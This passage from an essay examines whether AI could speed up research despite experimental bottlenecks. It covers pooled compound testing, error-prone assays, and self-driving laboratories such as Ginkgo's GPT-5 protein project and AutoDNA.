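Its example of clever people removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using better methods and equipment. Later progress supports the argument better, since a machine can now sequence a human genome in about a day. But engineers had to build and test those machines, and an AI would need a workshop to do the same.

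Preparing for every possible answer has a precedent in satellite navigation. According to the supplement, the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Physicists usually say instead that a test satellite launched in 1977 had a relativity correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the amount Einstein's theory predicts, and switched it on. This avoided the risk of a wasted launch, but the engineers still needed a measurement, and they had only two main possibilities to prepare for. A doctor with ten guesses about the cause of a disease can't give every patient a drug for each one without risking the side effects of them all.

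The boldest suggestion is to send a laboratory a single order for a bacterium that carries the genes to make every drug the AI wants to try. The supplement doesn't give an example of anyone doing this. Designing such a bacterium would probably take many experiments, unless the AI could predict how the new genes would behave in a cell, which current models do badly.

### One active compound in 1,000

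Clever planning can save time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a parasite, and each test takes two weeks because the parasites have to grow. Testing one compound at a time would take about 500 tests on average, or 19 years.

The alternative is to mix compounds and test the mixtures. Each compound gets a number from 1 to 1,000, written in binary with ten digits. The first pool contains every compound whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second pool every compound with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. Each pool contains about half the compounds. In binary, 613 is 1001100101. If compound 613 is the active one, the first, fourth, fifth, eighth and tenth pools will kill the parasites and the others won't, so the ten results give its number in binary.

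| Strategy | Tests | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compound after another | About 500 | About 500 | 19 years |
| One pool after another, halving the candidates each time | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| All 1,000 compounds side by side | 1,000 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Ten overlapping pools side by side | 10 | 1 | 2 weeks |

Ten pools take 20 weeks if the AI chooses each one after seeing the result of the last, but only two weeks if it plans them all in advance. A laboratory with enough robots could also get the answer in two weeks, without clever planning, by testing every compound. Good planning and high throughput can therefore substitute for each other.

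Neither of them changes the two-week wait for each result, however clever the AI is. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a project with 25 experiments takes nearly a year.

Pooling often works less well than this. Five hundred compounds in one dish might together poison the parasites even if none would alone. If compounds 5 and 6 are both active, the results point to compound 7, which is inactive.

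Suppose the parasites can tolerate only ten compounds at once. The laboratory could test 100 pools of ten, then test each compound in the successful pool separately, which takes 110 tests and four weeks. Or it could arrange the compounds in ten 10-by-10 grids and pool each row and each column. This takes 200 tests but only two weeks, because the active compound is where the successful row and column cross and no second round is needed. An AI with plenty of laboratory space but little time would choose the grids.

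### When the tests are unreliable

The original ten-pool plan also fails if any pool gives the wrong result. If each has a 5 per cent chance of error, all ten will be right only 60 per cent of the time, and a single error usually points to the wrong compound without any warning. Testing every pool three times and taking the majority result raises the chance of a correct answer to 93 per cent, and five times raises it to 99 per cent. The repeats can run at once, so correcting for random errors takes 30 or 50 tests instead of 10 but needn't take longer.

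Better pooling could reduce those numbers, but only to a limit. An error-free yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit of information. With a 5 per cent error rate, it supplies at most 0.71 bits, so reliably finding one compound in 1,000 takes at least 14 tests on average. With a 20 per cent error rate, it takes at least 36.

Repeating a test helps only if the errors are independent. If the parasites come from an unusually hardy batch, every repeat with that batch may fail for the same reason. A quick test can also measure the wrong thing, as counts of irregular heartbeats did for heart-attack survivors. The supplement's plan to replace one reliable test with many rough ones works well against random error, but it doesn't correct a flaw that every repeat shares.

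Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is only partly informative. These tests are therefore harder to learn from than their speed and cost alone suggest.

### Choosing the next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry out most of them. The idea is older than language models. In 2009 Ross King and his colleagues described Adam, a robot scientist that studied which yeast genes code for 13 enzymes. According to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, Adam formulated and tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. The OECD describes robot scientists that look for quick, cheap experiments to decide between rival hypotheses.

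King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has now added language models. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the new system searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology, and that the researchers combined these with measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. Even with robots, the laboratory tested far less than the system proposed. It tested hypotheses about only five of the amino acids, and The Brighter Side describes results for just five pairings of a nutrient with a chemical that stresses the yeast.

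One of the failures was useful. The system had predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results didn't support the mechanism it proposed. The laboratory had measured the cells' growth and many substances inside them, and these measurements pointed to another compound, aminoadipate. Adding aminoadipate improved growth by about 7 per cent for each extra millimole per litre. Brunnsåker's *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* calls this a partial rescue.

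In another case, the system proposed that proline would protect yeast from formic acid. The laboratory had used proline as a control in an earlier experiment, and the measurements, already in the system's database, contradicted the idea. The system therefore gave a test of this idea lower priority.

These are small examples of the supplement's recommendations to get more information from each test and to check old data before running a new one. They concern simple effects in one of the best-studied organisms in biology. People chose the scope of the research, refilled supplies and carried plates between machines. It is unclear whether a yeast biologist with the same equipment would have chosen better or worse experiments.

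*Genesis* (2024) describes a much larger robot scientist that the group is developing, with 1,000 small vessels for growing yeast. The group aims to start and run 1,000 cycles of experiments a day in parallel. But yeast takes hours to grow, so an experiment can't use the results of the 999 that start alongside it.

### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

Ginkgo's laboratory has run one of the largest published projects of this kind. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The process uses a mixture of DNA, salts, nutrients and an extract of burst bacteria. GPT-5 designed the mixtures. Robots then made them in 384-well plates and measured how brightly the green fluorescent protein they produced glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

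The team tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, most of them in six rounds. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the lowest published cost of $698. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Yellowstone Public Radio reported on it.

GPT-5 probably deserves credit for only part of that saving. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the record recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard protocol set the amounts of both, using 17 per cent less extract and 42 per cent less DNA than the record recipe. At the published prices, and with the same yield, that change alone would have achieved half of the total saving by reducing the cost to about $560 a gram. But using less extract might well have lowered the yield, and the best mixture made 27 per cent more protein per litre. GPT-5's choice of other ingredients therefore seems to have helped, though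 staff also switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract partway through.

Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the earlier team's paper, so differences between the two laboratories could also explain some of the gap. A better baseline would be the same robots running the same number of tests, with people or a standard optimisation program choosing the mixtures.

The first round came closest to what an internet-only AI could do, because GPT-5 designed 7,502 mixtures from its training, before it had any experimental results. It also suggested several of the cheap ingredients that had made the earlier record possible, before the researchers showed it the paper reporting that record. Reading alone produced good ideas, but the laboratory had to test them to find out which ones worked. One phosphate compound, for example, did not help.

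Performance jumped in the fourth round. By then the researchers had given GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer, the record-setting paper and more detailed data, and had improved the extract and DNA. They made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The reactions usually took 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days of the project's six months. A better-organised laboratory could probably go much faster. But with six rounds, GPT-5 had only five chances to use the results of one round to design the next, however many mixtures the robots tested in each.

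The project still needed a lot of human work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols for the robots, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and changed some solutions after GPT-5 flagged in its notes how much repeated measurements varied. They also tested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six were visible in a standard laboratory test.

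### Planning a longer procedure

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves more of the planning to AI. Its agents read papers, choose chemicals, write the code that operates the instruments and revise the procedure if the result is poor. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* that AutoDNA stored a 46-character quotation in DNA and read it back correctly. This took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, and people only had to refill the chemicals.

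*Nature* published a later version of the study on 4 November 2026. According to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), the published experiment took 11,382 operations and recovered the data without error, while people restocked supplies and maintained the machines.

In 2019, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington used an automated device to store the word "hello" in DNA and read it back in about 21 hours, or roughly four hours per character. Wu and colleagues' system, AutoDNA, took three and a half hours per character. Since AutoDNA was only slightly faster, its advance is in planning a long procedure and using general-purpose equipment.

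Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that AutoDNA ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster. In the 2025 version of the study, Wu and colleagues compared it with the same machines running the same procedures one after another. AutoDNA cut the total time for one set of experiments from 1,435 minutes to 399. Throughput rose, but no single reaction finished sooner. A competent laboratory manager would also have run some procedures side by side, so the advantage over people is probably smaller.

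Over five rounds of changes, AutoDNA raised the yield for each letter added to a DNA strand from 93 to about 98 per cent, close to what experts had achieved by hand.

Faster experiments are less useful if nobody interprets the results correctly, as the dispute over A-Lab's new materials showed. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that A-Lab now runs cycles of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

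### What robots find difficult

These laboratories do best when they repeat similar procedures many times. If a robot needs 60 hours of preparation for a task that takes a person three hours, it saves no labour until it has done the task more than 20 times. A scientist who needs the task done once will do it by hand. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* acknowledges that many automated systems sit underused because their designers built them for only one or two procedures. AutoDNA's agents could reduce this problem because they write the control code from the instruments' manuals.

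Briefly's *Automated robot 'scientists' spark debate over the future of lab work* reports that current systems struggle with work that requires dexterity, and that some researchers doubt they would be useful without a clear measure of progress. The brightness of a fluorescent protein is an unusually convenient measure, and it is much harder to put a number on whether a mouse has recovered from surgery or whether an unexpected pattern deserves a closer look.

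Experiments on animals and patients have lower throughput and higher latency. A laboratory can fill another plate with 384 reactions in minutes, but breeding more mice takes longer, and so does finding people who are ill and willing to take part. Hebenstreit and colleagues' upper estimate of a 25-fold speed-up for physical tasks doesn't include time spent waiting for biological processes.

Better trial design can still save time. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments at once against a single group of patients receiving ordinary care. Within about three months it found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. An AI might design many trials like this, but hospitals would have to run them. RECOVERY found the answer so quickly only because many patients were seriously ill and the outcome was clear within weeks.

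Nobody can run a thousand copies of a large facility like CERN's collider side by side, the way a lab can run hundreds of small experiments in the wells of one plate. An AI could choose better measurements for the collider to make, or find patterns in its data that physicists have missed. But if answering a question requires collisions at a higher energy, somebody has to build another machine.

### Firms that sell the missing experiments

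Jason Kelly, chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, argues in *The Future of Labs is Autonomous, Not Just Automated* that the slow, manual production of good experimental data limits progress more than ideas or data analysis do. Ginkgo sells automated laboratory work and the reaction mix that came out of the GPT-5 project, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that experimental data are scarce and that its robots can supply them.

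OpenAI also says that biology still requires testing, however many designs a model can generate. This is a little more persuasive, because OpenAI sells AI reasoning and might prefer customers to think that reasoning is enough. But it said this while announcing its work with Ginkgo, so it wasn't neutral either.

Independent evidence supports part of Kelly's argument, since a shortage of the right measurements seems to have held back the large cell models. His claim that ideas and analysis aren't the constraint is harder to defend, because cheaper early experiments didn't stop the decline in new drugs per dollar. If Scannell and Bosley are right to blame poor tests, robots that run more of the same tests would have the same problem.
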